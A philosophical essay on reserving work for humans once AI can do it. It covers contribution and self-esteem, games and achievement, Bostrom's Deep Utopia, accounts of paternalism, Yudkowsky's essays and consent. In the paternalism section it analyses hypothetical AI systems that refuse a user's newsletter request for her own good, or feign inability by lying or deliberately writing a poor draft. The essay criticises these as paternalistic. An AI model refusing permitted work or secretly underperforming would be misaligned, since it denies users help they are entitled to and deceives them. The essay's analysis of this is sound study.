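Therefore, reserving work does not preserve the self-esteem that it was meant to preserve.

The argument does not apply to people like Holmes, who enjoy the activity for its own sake. It is related to Elster's objection to guaranteed jobs, but it applies even to work that is worth what it costs.

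### Workers who could be replaced

The second premise seems to give the wrong answer for ordinary jobs. If a bus driver had not been hired, one of the forty other applicants would have driven her route, and the passengers would have got to work at the same time. She fails the dependence test, and unless she drives better than the others would have, she fails the improvement test too. Yet hardly anyone thinks bus drivers contribute nothing. Either most workers' pride in their work is unjustified, or people can contribute even when they are replaceable.

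Perhaps the bus driver makes a difference somewhere else. If the runner-up had got the job, he would have left his own in a warehouse, and some parcels would have gone out late. A machine that stands idle so that a person can work usually has nothing comparable to do. The driver's effect on other work explains why replaceable workers matter when jobs are plentiful, but not why they matter in a slump, when the other forty applicants are all unemployed. She then adds nothing to total output, but her passengers are still right to thank her.

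A better reply is that each bus driver belongs to a group that the city can't do without. If all the drivers stayed at home, the buses would stop, even in a slump. Once buses drive themselves, the city can do without the whole group. This is the most plausible version of the second premise. Cordasco and Véliz often write as if workers needed to be "uniquely suited" to their tasks, but very few ever were. Most are indispensable only as part of a group, and AI threatens to take that away.

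Taking credit may not require even that much. Suppose a lifeguard swims out and pulls a drowning man ashore while a rescue drone hovers behind her, ready to drop him a float if she is too slow. She saved him, and he should thank her. Now suppose the drone would have reached him sooner, but the beach manager grounded it so that she could experience saving someone. She still pulled him out, but the rescue is now embarrassing, and the man may be furious when he finds out. The drone could have replaced her in both cases, but in the second somebody held it back for her benefit while a man was drowning.

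### When somebody arranges the need

If the hospital has firmly ruled out the machine, its patients really do need the radiologist, and she is right that 52 women would have gone undiagnosed without her. Cordasco and Véliz would say that someone has artificially engineered her importance. That is true, but people's decisions create many needs. A tax accountant's clients need her only because a legislature wrote a complicated tax code, and her help is still real. The radiologist's case is unusual because the hospital created the need so that she could meet it.

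A firefighter who sets fires is a much worse case of the same thing. He lights a barn at night, answers the alarm, and leads a family out of the farmhouse next door. The danger was real and the family would have died without his help, so he passes the production and dependence tests. But he has nothing to be proud of, because they would have been far better off if he had stayed at home.

The firefighter caused the danger himself, which the radiologist did not. Suppose instead that the fire chief lights the fires to keep a devoted crew in work, and the crew don't know. Each of them can truthfully say that he was brave and that people needed him, but that would probably be little comfort once he learned that the chief had set the fires.

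Suppose a small town has a volunteer fire brigade, and the neighbouring city offers to cover the town with engines that would arrive just as quickly and cost the same. The town declines because the brigade means so much to the volunteers. The town has therefore chosen to need them. But it doesn't cause the fires, no house burns longer as a result, and everyone knows about the offer. Most people would say that the volunteers protect their neighbours and are right to be proud of it. If the city's engines could arrive ten minutes sooner, though, a decent volunteer would tell the town to accept.

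A contribution can be real even if somebody arranged the need for it. The arrangement spoils it if the people the work serves end up worse off or the worker has to be fooled about it. The case of the photographs resembles the actual brigade, while the case of the scans resembles a brigade that arrives late. Cordasco and Véliz draw a conclusion about reserved work in general, but in their most persuasive example the machine does the job better and lives are at stake.

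They are right about the janitor, though, and for a further reason. A school can make itself depend on him for clean floors by banning cleaning machines, but he was proud of supporting his family. Once a basic income supports them, a government could restore that pride only by following the fire chief's policy and taking the income away, so that his children would go without if he stopped working. If he is also proud of the floors, reserving the cleaning for humans might protect that pride.

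The third premise, that workers who know will lose their pride, is a prediction that Cordasco and Véliz mostly offer as an intuition. The participants in the Marienthal job guarantee felt that their standing had risen although they knew why their jobs existed, but no machine was available to do their work. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) includes a case that supports the premise. Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player was no longer at the top.

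Lee's despair suggests that the exception for people like Holmes is less secure than it looks, because a Go champion surely loves hard problems. But Lee was also used to being the best in the world, and pride in being the best is more fragile than pride in being good at something. A club player who regularly loses to his neighbour has always known that others could beat him, so an AI that plays better than he does needn't spoil his enjoyment of the game.

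### Tasks in which the person is part of the product

The argument does not apply to human-essential tasks, such as tournament chess, because a machine's version is a different good, and a worse one for the recipient. Cordasco and Véliz recognize this in Elena's case, where readers may still prefer novels that a person wrote.

The podcaster Spencer Greenberg gives a simpler example in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A wedding guest who has promised to give a speech could have an AI write it. Even a very good speech might disappoint the couple if he had put no thought of his own into it. If he writes the speech himself, he passes all three tests. He passes the improvement test because an AI could not give the couple his own thought, which is what they wanted.

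One test of whether a task is human-essential is whether the recipients would mind an AI doing it if they knew all about the swap. Often only part of a job passes this test. A patient may want a person to tell her that she has cancer but not care whether a person or an AI read the scan. In that case, only giving her the news is human-essential, even if a doctor did both. Cordasco and Véliz list the belief that empathy is an important part of the service among the comforting things a radiologist might tell herself, but whether it is also true depends on her patients.

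Danaher and Nyholm apply the same thought to manufacturing. In their imaginary furniture factory, machines make safer and cheaper tables than people could, and workers at the end of the line carve their own designs into the wood. They insist that "work is not charity", so a firm can't just invent tasks to give every product a human touch. But if customers like the carving, the carvers are meeting a real demand. Sticks, a real furniture company, finishes every piece with hand-drawn artwork.

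Tasks can stop needing a human when people's tastes change. Greenberg has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but some of her friends already prefer an AI. They may no longer value a listener for being human, and may find a human less patient than an AI.

Bostrom thinks people could create more human-essential tasks on purpose. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he suggests that someone could give a friend a purpose by coming to want the friend to do something in person. If the friend cares, he then has a real reason to do it, and no robot can do it for him. A review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls this "gimmicky". Its example is a person who pledges to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest, so that the climber can make a positive difference by preventing sadness that would exist only because of the pledge.

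Bostrom's better examples are traditions, which would not really continue if robots performed the rituals. Similarly, a grandmother who wants her grandson to play the violin at her birthday party wants to hear *him*, and would want that even if playing did him no good. Someone who adopts a wish only so that a friend can fulfil it has arranged a need, as the hospital did. One way to tell an arranged need from a real one is to ask whether the person would still have the wish if the friend found some other purpose.

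### Why reserved work is not quite a game

People find value in golf even though carrying the ball to the hole would be easier. Perhaps they can also find value in doing work that AI could do but leaves to them.

Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka, in his half of *Games and the Good* (with Tasioulas), divides this definition into three parts. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. It has rules that forbid the most efficient means of reaching that goal. The players accept those rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine has a goal and an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would buy the machine if he could.

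A reserved task has a goal and a rule against the most efficient way of reaching it, so what matters most is whether the worker accepts the rule. If the radiologist wishes the hospital would switch the machine on, she is in the farmer's position. If she accepts the ban because she likes the challenge, she is playing a game in which her mistakes harm other women. The residents could accept a ban on software much more innocently, because the captions are just as good without it.

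Hurka argues that games are valuable because they are difficult, and that achieving a difficult goal is good in itself, however trivial the goal. In his simple model, each goal a person achieves is worth one point, plus another point for each smaller goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a resident dates a photograph from a car and a shop sign, works out the street from a church tower and the slope of a hill, and combines the date and the street into a caption. The four clues are worth one point each. The date and the street are worth three each, because each rests on two clues. The caption is worth seven, because it rests on the other six. That makes seventeen points, whereas seven unrelated facts about the town would earn her only seven. If she asks a program for the caption, she skips the steps that would have earned most of the points.

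Hurka calls the model artificial, and nobody should take its numbers too seriously, but it shows how work can have value for the worker even if nobody needs the product. He finds a further value in doing a difficult thing *because* it is difficult. A professional golfer who plays only for money achieves something without loving the challenge, as would a resident who captions photographs only for the wage. *Games and the Good Life* takes the broader view that playing is valuable as well as achieving, and it accepts that people can find both outside games.

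Hurka does not think games can replace useful work. In Suits's imagined utopia, where people can order houses by telepathy, one character builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. People there could also go through the same steps as today's farmers and doctors. But if pressing a button would produce the food or cure the disease, Hurka thinks their efforts would lack the extra value of actually feeding or curing anyone. That is why he admires the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. A reserved task falls between a game and useful work. An AI could do it, but the reserver has ruled that out, so a resident's captions do inform people who would otherwise have had none.

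Danaher and Nyholm seem to disagree with Hurka about difficulty. They assess an achievement by the value of the result, whether the person caused it by more than luck, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. But they add that nobody can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. This is right for most work, though it sounds wrong for games, where arbitrary difficulty is the point. An audience applauds a pianist who plays a piece for the left hand alone because they came to hear it played that way, but a surgeon who chose to operate one-handed would lose his licence for putting the patient at risk needlessly. Work reserved for humans can earn the pianist's kind of credit only where the handicap doesn't damage the result.

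### Obstacles that people know about

Bostrom relies heavily on obstacles of this kind. *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a world in which machines do everything better than people, including what people now do for themselves. According to Hammerton's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as "shallow redundancy", which a good leisure culture could cure. Deep redundancy begins when tiny robots can exercise a person's body during sleep and a machine can write new skills directly into the brain. Even going for a run or learning French is then pointless as a means to an end.

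Bostrom's main remedy is artificial purpose. People set themselves a goal that includes restrictions on how to reach it, as golfers do, so handing the task to a machine would not achieve it. AI could design tasks that challenge them. The *Book Review* gives its strongest praise to a bolder idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to deliberately create scarcity in zones without utopia's safety net, where a climber who fell into a crevasse could die.

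The review also raises the case of a dying climber who changes her mind and calls for help. If nobody comes, others are letting her die to keep the danger real, and her earlier wish to take the risk may seem a poor reason for that. The review gives a reason to doubt that sport would survive, too. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift, and the champion might be whoever hadn't had to miss a training session for something like a funeral.

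Other critics ask whether artificial purpose can make a life meaningful. Hammerton reports that, on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and redundant effort would not. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom neither defends it against rival theories nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against much more pleasure. Another *Book review*, on the site GreaterWrong, objects that Bostrom pays too much attention to the values of people like himself, because those values might not last in such a different world.

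Still, Bostrom's golfer can take pride in a real achievement, which the deceived radiologist can't. Suppose a father is much better at chess than his daughter. If he secretly plays badly so that she wins, she is proud of beating him when she hasn't really done so. If he openly starts without his queen and she wins, she is rightly proud of beating him without his queen. In both games he evens up the same lopsided contest for her sake. But in the open game she takes credit only for winning with the handicap, so she can't later discover it and lose her reason to be proud.

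A known obstacle can give value that a disguised one cannot, for two reasons. The player's pride is based on a true description of what she did, and she has accepted the obstacle, which she could not do without knowing about it. Accepting it also allows her to love the challenge for its own sake, which Hurka considers valuable. A disguised obstacle may still make her work hard and develop real skill, but it gives her a false idea of what she has achieved, and keeping her happy may mean never telling her about it.

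If this is right, the council should tell its residents that it has chosen to have the photographs captioned by hand. They can then rightly be proud of having captioned forty thousand photographs by hand, and the council can truthfully add that the town will use the captions. But it can't truthfully say that the town had no other way to get them. People who wanted to hear that will be disappointed, and no honest way of reserving tasks for humans can change this.

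Being open with the worker is not enough when leaving them the task harms somebody else. The chess handicap affects only the father and daughter, and both have accepted it. The radiologist might know all about the machine and gladly do without it, but the women she screens would still get less accurate readings.

### Play, excellence and collaboration

Cordasco and Véliz suggest three other sources of self-esteem to replace those that automation takes away, the most obvious of which is play. Games offer difficulty and mastery without the tedium of office work, and a person who dislikes one game can try another. But Cordasco and Véliz admit that a life of only games might feel somewhat empty, because helping others may be the most important source of self-esteem. This is a large concession, because it means that games don't meet the need to contribute.

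So they add the "life of excellence", an idea from Aristotle. If people no longer had to work, they could become better parents, friends and citizens. They could sit with a friend whose marriage has ended, or join a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people deliberate about public questions. These are mostly human-essential tasks. The friend wants company from someone who knows what a break-up feels like, and an assembly of machines would not be citizens governing themselves. A person who does these things well can pass all three tests without anyone having to hold a machine back.

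There may not be enough of these tasks, or they may go to people who already have plenty. If a town of 20,000 adults convened an assembly of 100 people four times a year, each adult would serve about once in fifty years. Friendship has no such limit, but people without friends have the least access to it, and for some of them a job was the main way to meet anyone. Cordasco and Véliz worry that women and minorities might be left caring for everyone else while the powerful play, and that the benefits of AI might go mainly to those who own it. They also fear that machines will take over the meaningful parts of work first, because the dreary parts are harder to automate.

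Their remaining suggestion is to design AI to work with people instead of replacing them. They say that the self-esteem people get from work would then be safe, but this seems too optimistic. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish several ways of working with machines. Someone who designs a car and supervises the robots that build it may still have much to be proud of. Someone who maintains the robots is more like a member of a musician's road crew, and a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has little chance to use judgment. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that new opportunities for achievement in other jobs may offset the losses in one, so there need not be fewer opportunities overall. He thinks the warehouse worker's real complaint is a lack of autonomy. He may be right, but new opportunities elsewhere don't much help someone who can't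 get one of those jobs.

Collaboration can also make results worse. Cordasco and Véliz cite a study in which an AI's input made radiologists perform worse by increasing their confidence in their wrong predictions. They hope better design will reduce such mistakes, but they recognise that firms may prefer machines that replace people, since machines don't complain or take holidays.

The screening example shows what successful collaboration would require. Suppose the radiologist, who finds 52 of the 60 cancers on her own, would catch two of the three that the machine misses. If the hospital uses both, and she never overrules the machine when it is right, they find 59. Two women are better off because of her, so she passes even the improvement test, though nobody reserved a task for her. But if she also dismisses three real cancers the machine flagged, the total falls to 56, one fewer than the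 machine would find alone.

Her contribution is now two cancers in 10,000 scans. Those two catches matter a great deal to the women concerned, though her days at work might be long and dull. If next year's machine finds those two cancers by itself, she will be doing a reserved task, even though her job title, screen and routine may stay the same. She and the hospital will find out only if somebody keeps counting what she catches.

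## Respect and paternalism

Suppose the council has told the residents about the software, the residents' captions are as good as the software's, and nobody in the town loses by having people write them. A resident could still call the council paternalistic, on the grounds that it had no business deciding what was good for her. Philosophers disagree about what paternalism is, and the disagreement matters here because people who reserve tasks usually withhold help and rarely force anyone to do anything.

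### Three accounts of paternalism

In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described paternalism as interference with a person's liberty of action for that person's good. His later version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions: someone's act or omission interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for them. Consent can be missing even if nobody has objected, because people may not know about the interference. Threats and lies clearly interfere. Dworkin is less sure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good without his consent, but the pills are hers, and it isn't obvious that moving them limits his liberty.

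For Seana Shiffrin, an act can be paternalistic without interfering with anyone. On her definition, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgment or action for someone else's, on a matter within his control, because she thinks hers is better (Hausman 2018, *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*). In Shiffrin's best-known example, a man asks a friend to help him build some shelves, and she refuses because she thinks it would be good for him to learn carpentry and doesn't trust him to learn without a push (Begon, *Recent Work on: Paternalism*). She hasn't coerced him, and he can still hire a carpenter, but Shiffrin counts the refusal as paternalistic. If the friend had refused because she was busy, the refusal would not have been paternalistic.

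Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism depends on the helper's opinion of the person helped. A paternalist tries to improve someone's life because he doubts that she could manage the matter well herself, even with the relevant information. He may doubt her reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions. It isn't paternalistic to act on the belief that someone is blamelessly ignorant of a fact, because such ignorance isn't one of these faults. Quong thinks Shiffrin can't call it paternalistic to refuse to lend someone £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin, because the money is the lender's to control. Begon replies that the lender is trying to influence what the borrower does to his own body, which is the borrower's business. That seems right, and the same reply applies to the shelves. The friend's afternoon is hers to control, but she is trying to influence whether he learns carpentry,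 which is up to him.

Shiffrin and Quong can therefore both count a refusal to help as paternalistic, though Quong can only if the person refusing has a low opinion of the other's abilities. Dworkin's 1972 wording seems to exclude such refusals. His later version covers omissions, but only those that interfere with liberty or autonomy. *Internal and External Paternalism* broadens the condition further to include interference with a person's decision-making. That might cover the friend, who is trying to decide for him whether he takes up carpentry.

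### Four ways to reserve a task

Suppose a law bars AI from translating novels, for the translators' sake. It restricts publishers most directly, but it could still be paternalistic. Dworkin gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. He contrasts it with a law against air pollution, which protects people from a harm they never accepted. Similarly, the translation law protects a translator who wants to keep her work from her publisher's choices, so it isn't paternalistic towards her. Even John Stuart Mill, a leading critic of interference, accepted some laws that carried out workers' own wishes. But she may have a colleague who would rather let AI write his first drafts and have more free time. If legislators stop him only to protect her from his competition, they aren't acting for his good. If they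 stop him because they think drafting by hand is good for him, they are treating him paternalistically on Dworkin's and Shiffrin's accounts. On Quong's account, they must also think he is bad at judging such things for himself.

A developer could train a system to leave some of the work to its users. Suppose a saleswoman asks for a report, and the system gives her an outline and some questions to answer. Dworkin would struggle to find any interference unless she had paid for a system that writes reports, since she is no less free than she was before the product existed. Shiffrin would say that the developer has decided for her which parts of her job she should do. That objection would not apply if she had switched on a practice mode herself. For Quong, whether the design is paternalistic depends on whether the developer expects users like her to rely on the system out of weakness.

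The retired engineer's request for a gardening newsletter is the case most like the shelves. The system declines because she would get more out of writing it herself. Hausman has a similar example, in which Martha won't help Mary with a maths problem because Mary would do better to work it out alone. Refusing also saves Martha trouble, he points out, and he mentions a possible test, which is whether someone would act the same way without such a further reason. Friends nearly always have one, because helping takes time. A system that can write a newsletter in seconds saves almost no time or money by refusing, so its refusal is harder to explain by anything other than a judgment about what is good for her.

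Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without meaning to or noticing. An AI system that refuses tasks might likewise be paternalistic without intending it, though it may seem odd to say that software has a low opinion of anybody. Even if the system has no attitudes at all, the people who trained it to refuse presumably did have attitudes.

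Finally, the system could feign inability. If it tells the engineer that it can't match the club's style, it lies to her, and Dworkin lists lying among clear cases of interference. If it deliberately writes a bad draft, it deceives her without saying anything false, like the husband in another of Dworkin's examples, who replaces his sleeping pills with cough medicine to keep his wife from harming herself. Quong's condition is easy to meet here too, since the usual reason to hide the truth would be that she might make the "wrong" choice if she knew it.

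| Case | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law bars AI from a job | Yes, toward workers who want to use AI, if the ban is for their own good | Yes, toward the same workers | Only if legislators doubt those workers' ability to choose |
| A developer trains a system to hand work back | Usually not | Yes, unless the user chose it | Only if the developer doubts users' judgment or willpower |
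| A system declines a request for the user's good | Usually not | Yes | Only if the refusal rests on such doubts |
| A system feigns inability for the user's good | Yes | Yes | Yes, almost always |

An act can be paternalistic and still be right, and some paternalistic acts are worse than others. Cholbi thinks people should weigh how much good the act does against the way it intrudes on the other person's will. A woman who wants her friend to be thriftier might insist that he not give her a birthday present. She would intrude more if she disabled the adverts on his computer that feed his compulsive spending. Feigned inability gives the engineer no chance to object, so it would need a much larger benefit to justify it than an open refusal would. The benefit in the case of a gardening newsletter is too small.

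### Is it disrespectful to reserve a task?

Put as an argument, the resident's complaint runs as follows:

1. A reserver keeps a task from AI because the reserver thinks that doing it is good for the worker.
2. Whether the worker does the task is for the worker to decide.
3. So the reserver puts their own judgment in place of the worker's, on a matter that is hers to decide.
4. Anyone who does this treats the worker as less able than other people to run her own life.
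5. It is disrespectful to treat an adult that way.

Therefore, it is disrespectful to reserve a task for someone.

The first premise follows from what a reserved task is. The second is true of some reserved tasks but misleading about others. The newsletter is the engineer's own project, so she can decide how it gets written. The photographs, however, belong to the town. A resident can decide whether to take the captioning job, but she has no right to insist that the council buy software instead, just as a bus passenger has no right to insist that the city automate the bus. If the resident is free to turn the job down, the council has left her decision to her, and step 3 doesn't follow.

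The council could easily take that decision back, though. Hausman mentions "tough-love" conservatives who would cut unemployment insurance because they think it harms the unemployed by discouraging work. The council would be doing the same if it stopped a resident's income support because it thought a job would be better for her. Even a generous offer can be paternalistic. Cholbi imagines a woman who bribes a man to do what is good for him because she thinks he reasons less well than she does. The captioning wage would be such a bribe if the council set it high to lure people away from days it thought they were wasting. Cholbi adds that such offers seem to have nothing wrong with them apart from being paternalistic, which makes this one of the mildest forms of paternalism.

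The fourth premise comes from Quong, who holds that paternalism denies people their moral status as free and equal citizens. Turner (2024) rejects this in *Paternalism at a Distance*. Everyone makes mistakes about their own good, so we can expect a person to make one without thinking that she lacks the ability to choose. Her moral status also doesn't depend on how well she chooses. A legislator can believe, on good evidence, that most people save too little for old age without denying anyone's moral status.

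Turner suspects that the real worry is about social status, meaning what people think of one another and of themselves. If a government runs a scheme for people who supposedly can't cope, their neighbours may start to look down on them, especially in a society that is already very unequal. This danger is real, but it depends on attitudes that can change, and on who gets the work. A town that kept some captioning for "vulnerable adults" would risk stigmatising them, but it would stigmatise hardly anyone if the work were open to whoever wanted it.

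Another difficulty for Quong's view is that people constantly form low opinions of one another's judgment and act on them kindly. Volberg (2015) argues in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that Quong's account makes impossible demands if people also have a duty to reduce the amount of wrong in the world.

All of this weakens the fourth premise, but the complaint doesn't depend on it. Begon discusses a doctor who worries that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, and so operates before he wakes. The patient would have agreed, but he still has a grievance because the decision was his. Begon considers the view that a person's autonomy gives others a reason not to act on their distrust of her, even when the distrust is justified. Cholbi likewise thinks that people should defer to someone's choices even when she isn't choosing very competently.

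The same goes for a developer who never asks users whether they want work handed back, for fear that they will say no. Even if most would have said yes, the developer would have wronged them by taking a decision that belonged to them, without thinking them less able than other people. So the argument is strong where the second premise is true, as with the newsletter, and weak where the task belongs to somebody else.

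### Refusals, and reasons that concern everyone

A developer might answer that withholding help is not interference, since nobody is obliged to build another person's shelves. Cholbi doesn't think this makes a difference, because a paternalist predicts what the other person will do if she acts and if she doesn't, then picks whichever steers him better. That describes her motive fairly, but a refusal usually leaves the other person with more options than an active intervention does, and how many depends on who else could help. Someone whose friend refuses to build shelves can ask another friend or hire a carpenter. But if every large AI developer trained its systems to refuse newsletters, the engineer would be nearly as restricted as if a law had forbidden them. A small company can therefore build an assistant that nags its users to do things themselves and do little harm, while the same policy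 across the whole industry would need a much better justification.

A reserver may also be acting for a whole community, without thinking that anyone in it has poor judgment. Suppose the council of an island with two languages bans translation software from public meetings so that people will interpret for one another and slowly learn each other's language. Each islander might want neighbours he can talk to, and none of them can bring that about alone. Under Dworkin's definition and Quong's, this isn't paternalism toward an islander who would rather use the software, because the council isn't restricting him for his own sake. It might be under Shiffrin's, since she counts a park ranger as paternalistic if he stops a woman from making a dangerous climb because her husband would grieve if she fell. Begon reports that few philosophers share this intuition. The islander does have a complaint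 about how much his neighbours may ask of him for the sake of their common life, but he could make the same complaint about a tax.

This defence is easy to abuse. A council that publicly cites heritage but privately worries that the residents would otherwise drink all day still has a paternalistic motive.

### Help that takes over

Someone who does everything for another person can also fail to respect them. In another of Shiffrin's examples, a man is asking a question at a conference when another participant interrupts and asks it for him because she thinks she could put it more eloquently. The audience may well get a better question, but he has reason to feel insulted. Begon also describes George Tsai's argument that even good advice can be paternalistic if it comes before a person has had the chance to think. A daughter who mentions that she might change careers and immediately gets a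 ranked list of eleven careers, with reasons, has lost the chance to work out for herself what she wants. A very capable AI system could do this to people constantly, even if it is meant to help them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, worries that a powerful enough helper could take the purpose out of a person's whole life. His example is the Culture, a rich and kindly society in Iain M. Banks's novels, held together by superintelligent machines called Minds. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health. The one wish the Culture can't satisfy from within is its citizens' wish not to feel useless, so it goes out to improve less advanced civilisations. But the Minds could do this work better and faster than the citizens.

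Yudkowsky finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children fight the White Witch, but Aslan, a talking lion with divine powers, gathers the army and defeats her, so the children barely affect the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks people could likewise have health, wealth and freedom and no longer be the main characters in their own story, because a greater mind nearby settles whatever matters most.

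He hopes that people will gradually grow into minds greater than human ones, but he objects to putting such minds on the same playing field as people with their present emotions. The Minds don't need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He would either keep superintelligences off that field or give any new human-level minds emotions that would let them live happily beside a superintelligence. He rejects the remedy that a reserver is most likely to propose, which is to give people "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash".

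If Yudkowsky is right, the council's decision to leave the captions to residents is a bit like Aslan letting a child hold the sword. That comparison is harsh and not quite fair, because the software writes captions no better than the residents do, and no one is harmed while they write. Still, he would presumably see more point in keeping AI out of a large part of life, where people really decide what happens, than in giving them small jobs here and there.

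One of Yudkowsky's readers objected in the comments that he himself would never be the main character anyway, so he saw no reason to care. Most people already live in a world that others run, and a clerk may not feel much difference between a distant government and a distant Mind. That seems true of public affairs, but the clerk does run his own household, and a helper as capable as a Mind could take over that too. Another reader said Yudkowsky had confused the things people want to do for themselves with the things they just want done. When a tap breaks, people call a plumber, usually without worrying about their self-reliance. A third recalled a scene from one of Banks's later novels, in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, but it doesn't think this diminishes his achievement. The reader remembered a comparison with climbing a mountain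 that a helicopter could reach. That is a good answer for composers and climbers, whose achievement lies in how they do it, but not for the Culture's missionaries, who want to help somebody.

One commenter complained that Yudkowsky only states his intuitions and never argues for them. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know what else an argument about such basic values could look like. This leaves him vulnerable to the objection that matters most for paternalism. A reader told him to go and live where people needed him if he liked, "but please send me to the Culture", and added that if knowing the Culture existed would spoil such a life, Yudkowsky should modify himself and leave other people alone. An intuition that people need a destiny of their own is a weak justification for imposing one on someone who says she doesn't need it.

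### Stable rules or constant intervention

A few days later, Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) suggested a way to help people without taking over. He starts from legal precedent. He had assumed that judges followed it out of reverence for the past, but learned that a better reason is predictability. People can plan their lives if they know how the courts will treat what they do, even if the law isn't perfect.

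He argues that help can go wrong by cutting the link between a person's choices and what happens to her. Merely expecting reliable help can also take away the pressure to try, as sometimes happens to children with enormous trust funds.

To illustrate the broken link, he imagines an AI that wants a woman to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. This looks like a trivial amount of help, since she earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. For any earnings *e* up to a million dollars, she ends up with

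*e* + ($1,000,000 − *e*) = $1,000,000,

so her effort makes no difference to the total. Now suppose that the AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 whatever she does. She ends up with $1,000,000 + *e*, which is $1,999,750. She has received four thousand times as much help, yet every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. Yudkowsky thinks that the flat gift leaves her more in control of her life than the $250 does.

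A reader objected that the recipient's choices still matter a great deal under the top-up, because they determine whether she gets rich by working or by idling. That's true, and it may be the choice she cares about most. But she can't make herself richer or poorer within the range the top-up covers, and if she thinks her work keeps her out of poverty, she is mistaken.

Yudkowsky proposes giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and then leaving them alone. People would learn how the rules work and build accordingly, as they do with gravity when they design aeroplanes, rather than pray for exceptions.

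This suggests reserving tasks through public rules rather than through judgments about what is good for each person. Under a public rule that residents write the town's captions, a resident can take the job, train for a different one, or campaign against the rule. If an assistant instead studied her and decided each morning how much work would be good for her, she couldn't plan around its decisions, and she might suspect that it had arranged her day so that she would succeed. One of Yudkowsky's readers drew a parallel with welfare, saying he would much rather have a fixed payment for a fixed number of weeks than an official who decides whether the money would only encourage him to laze around the house.

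Turner reaches a similar view by considering respect. Quong believes that general policies are disrespectful because they ignore the differences between people. Turner thinks that ignoring those differences is more respectful, because a general law singles nobody out. For reserved tasks, Turner seems to be right that a general rule is less insulting. The saleswoman has less reason to mind getting an outline if everyone gets one than if the system has concluded that *she* needs the practice. But a general rule will also apply to an engineer who has already written two hundred newsletters and learned all she will from them. A setting that users can switch off would avoid both problems, and so would asking users what they want. Asking them would also fit the spirit of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, under which it matters whether people would endorse their own reliance on AI.

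One commenter doubted that stable rules could be simple, because the things people want from a better world are complicated. The rules might need an intelligence to apply them, which would put people back under the control of an alien mind, if a friendly one. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. Another reader wanted "fundamental choices", not just options inside a scheme that a friendly AI had devised. This worry is deeper, and making the rules simple doesn't answer it. A resident who can predict exactly how the council will treat her may still object that she had no part in making the rule.

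### How the reasons for help can insult

In her 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?", the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked the theory that society should compensate people for bad luck, including the bad luck of having little talent. She imagined the letters that a State Equality Board would have to send with the cheques. In its letter to the untalented, the board explains that other people don't value the little they can produce, so their more gifted fellow citizens will let them share in the proceeds. Anyone might be glad of the cheque, but the letter is humiliating, even though it only states the theory's reason for paying. Anderson wanted people to receive what they need to live as equals among their fellow citizens, and to claim it as equals, without first having to be pitied.

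A council could send the same kind of letter about the captions. It might announce that software can now do any work these residents are capable of, that they couldn't cope without a job, and that the council has therefore kept the captions for them. Or it might announce that many people in the town want to do something useful, that software leaves fewer chances to do so, and that the council has kept the captions for any resident who would like the work, with no loss of income for those who wouldn't. The photographs, the pay and the ban on software are the same. In both cases the council admits that a machine could do the job and says it is reserving the job for the workers' good. But the first announcement justifies the job by a defect in the people who take it, which leaves them much like the janitor whose job survives as a favour, while the second justifies it by a wish that the mayor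 might have too.

The kinder announcement also has to be sincere, and a council can learn to write it without believing it. Turner warns that officials who think they can do better for people may also think that they *are* better than them, and that citizens have good reason to watch for this. A resident can test the council by thanking it for the offer and saying that she would rather spend her days fishing. If the council meant what it said, it will give the job to someone else rather than send a social worker, which would show that it looks down on her.

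## Consent

If one resident can turn down the captioning job and go fishing, a neighbour who accepts it has made her own choice. But she can consent only for herself. Other residents pay her wages through their taxes, and a school will use her captions. Another resident would take the job if he could run the software and be home by noon. All of them have some claim to a say.

### Whose consent, and what kind

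The person who does the task must give actual consent, which means agreeing to it herself, knowing what the job is and being free to refuse.

People who receive the result of a task left to humans may have little at stake. A school has little to object to if a person writes its captions as well as the software would. A woman has far more to object to if a radiologist reads her scan because the hospital switched off a more accurate machine. The hospital could let patients opt out by having the machine read their scans on request. But a patient's silence is weaker evidence of consent than a yes, and it is no evidence if she has never heard of the machine.

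Taxpayers can't each opt out of paying the residents, or the money would soon run out. They can consent collectively by voting. The vote decides what the town will do, but the people who lost still haven't agreed to it.

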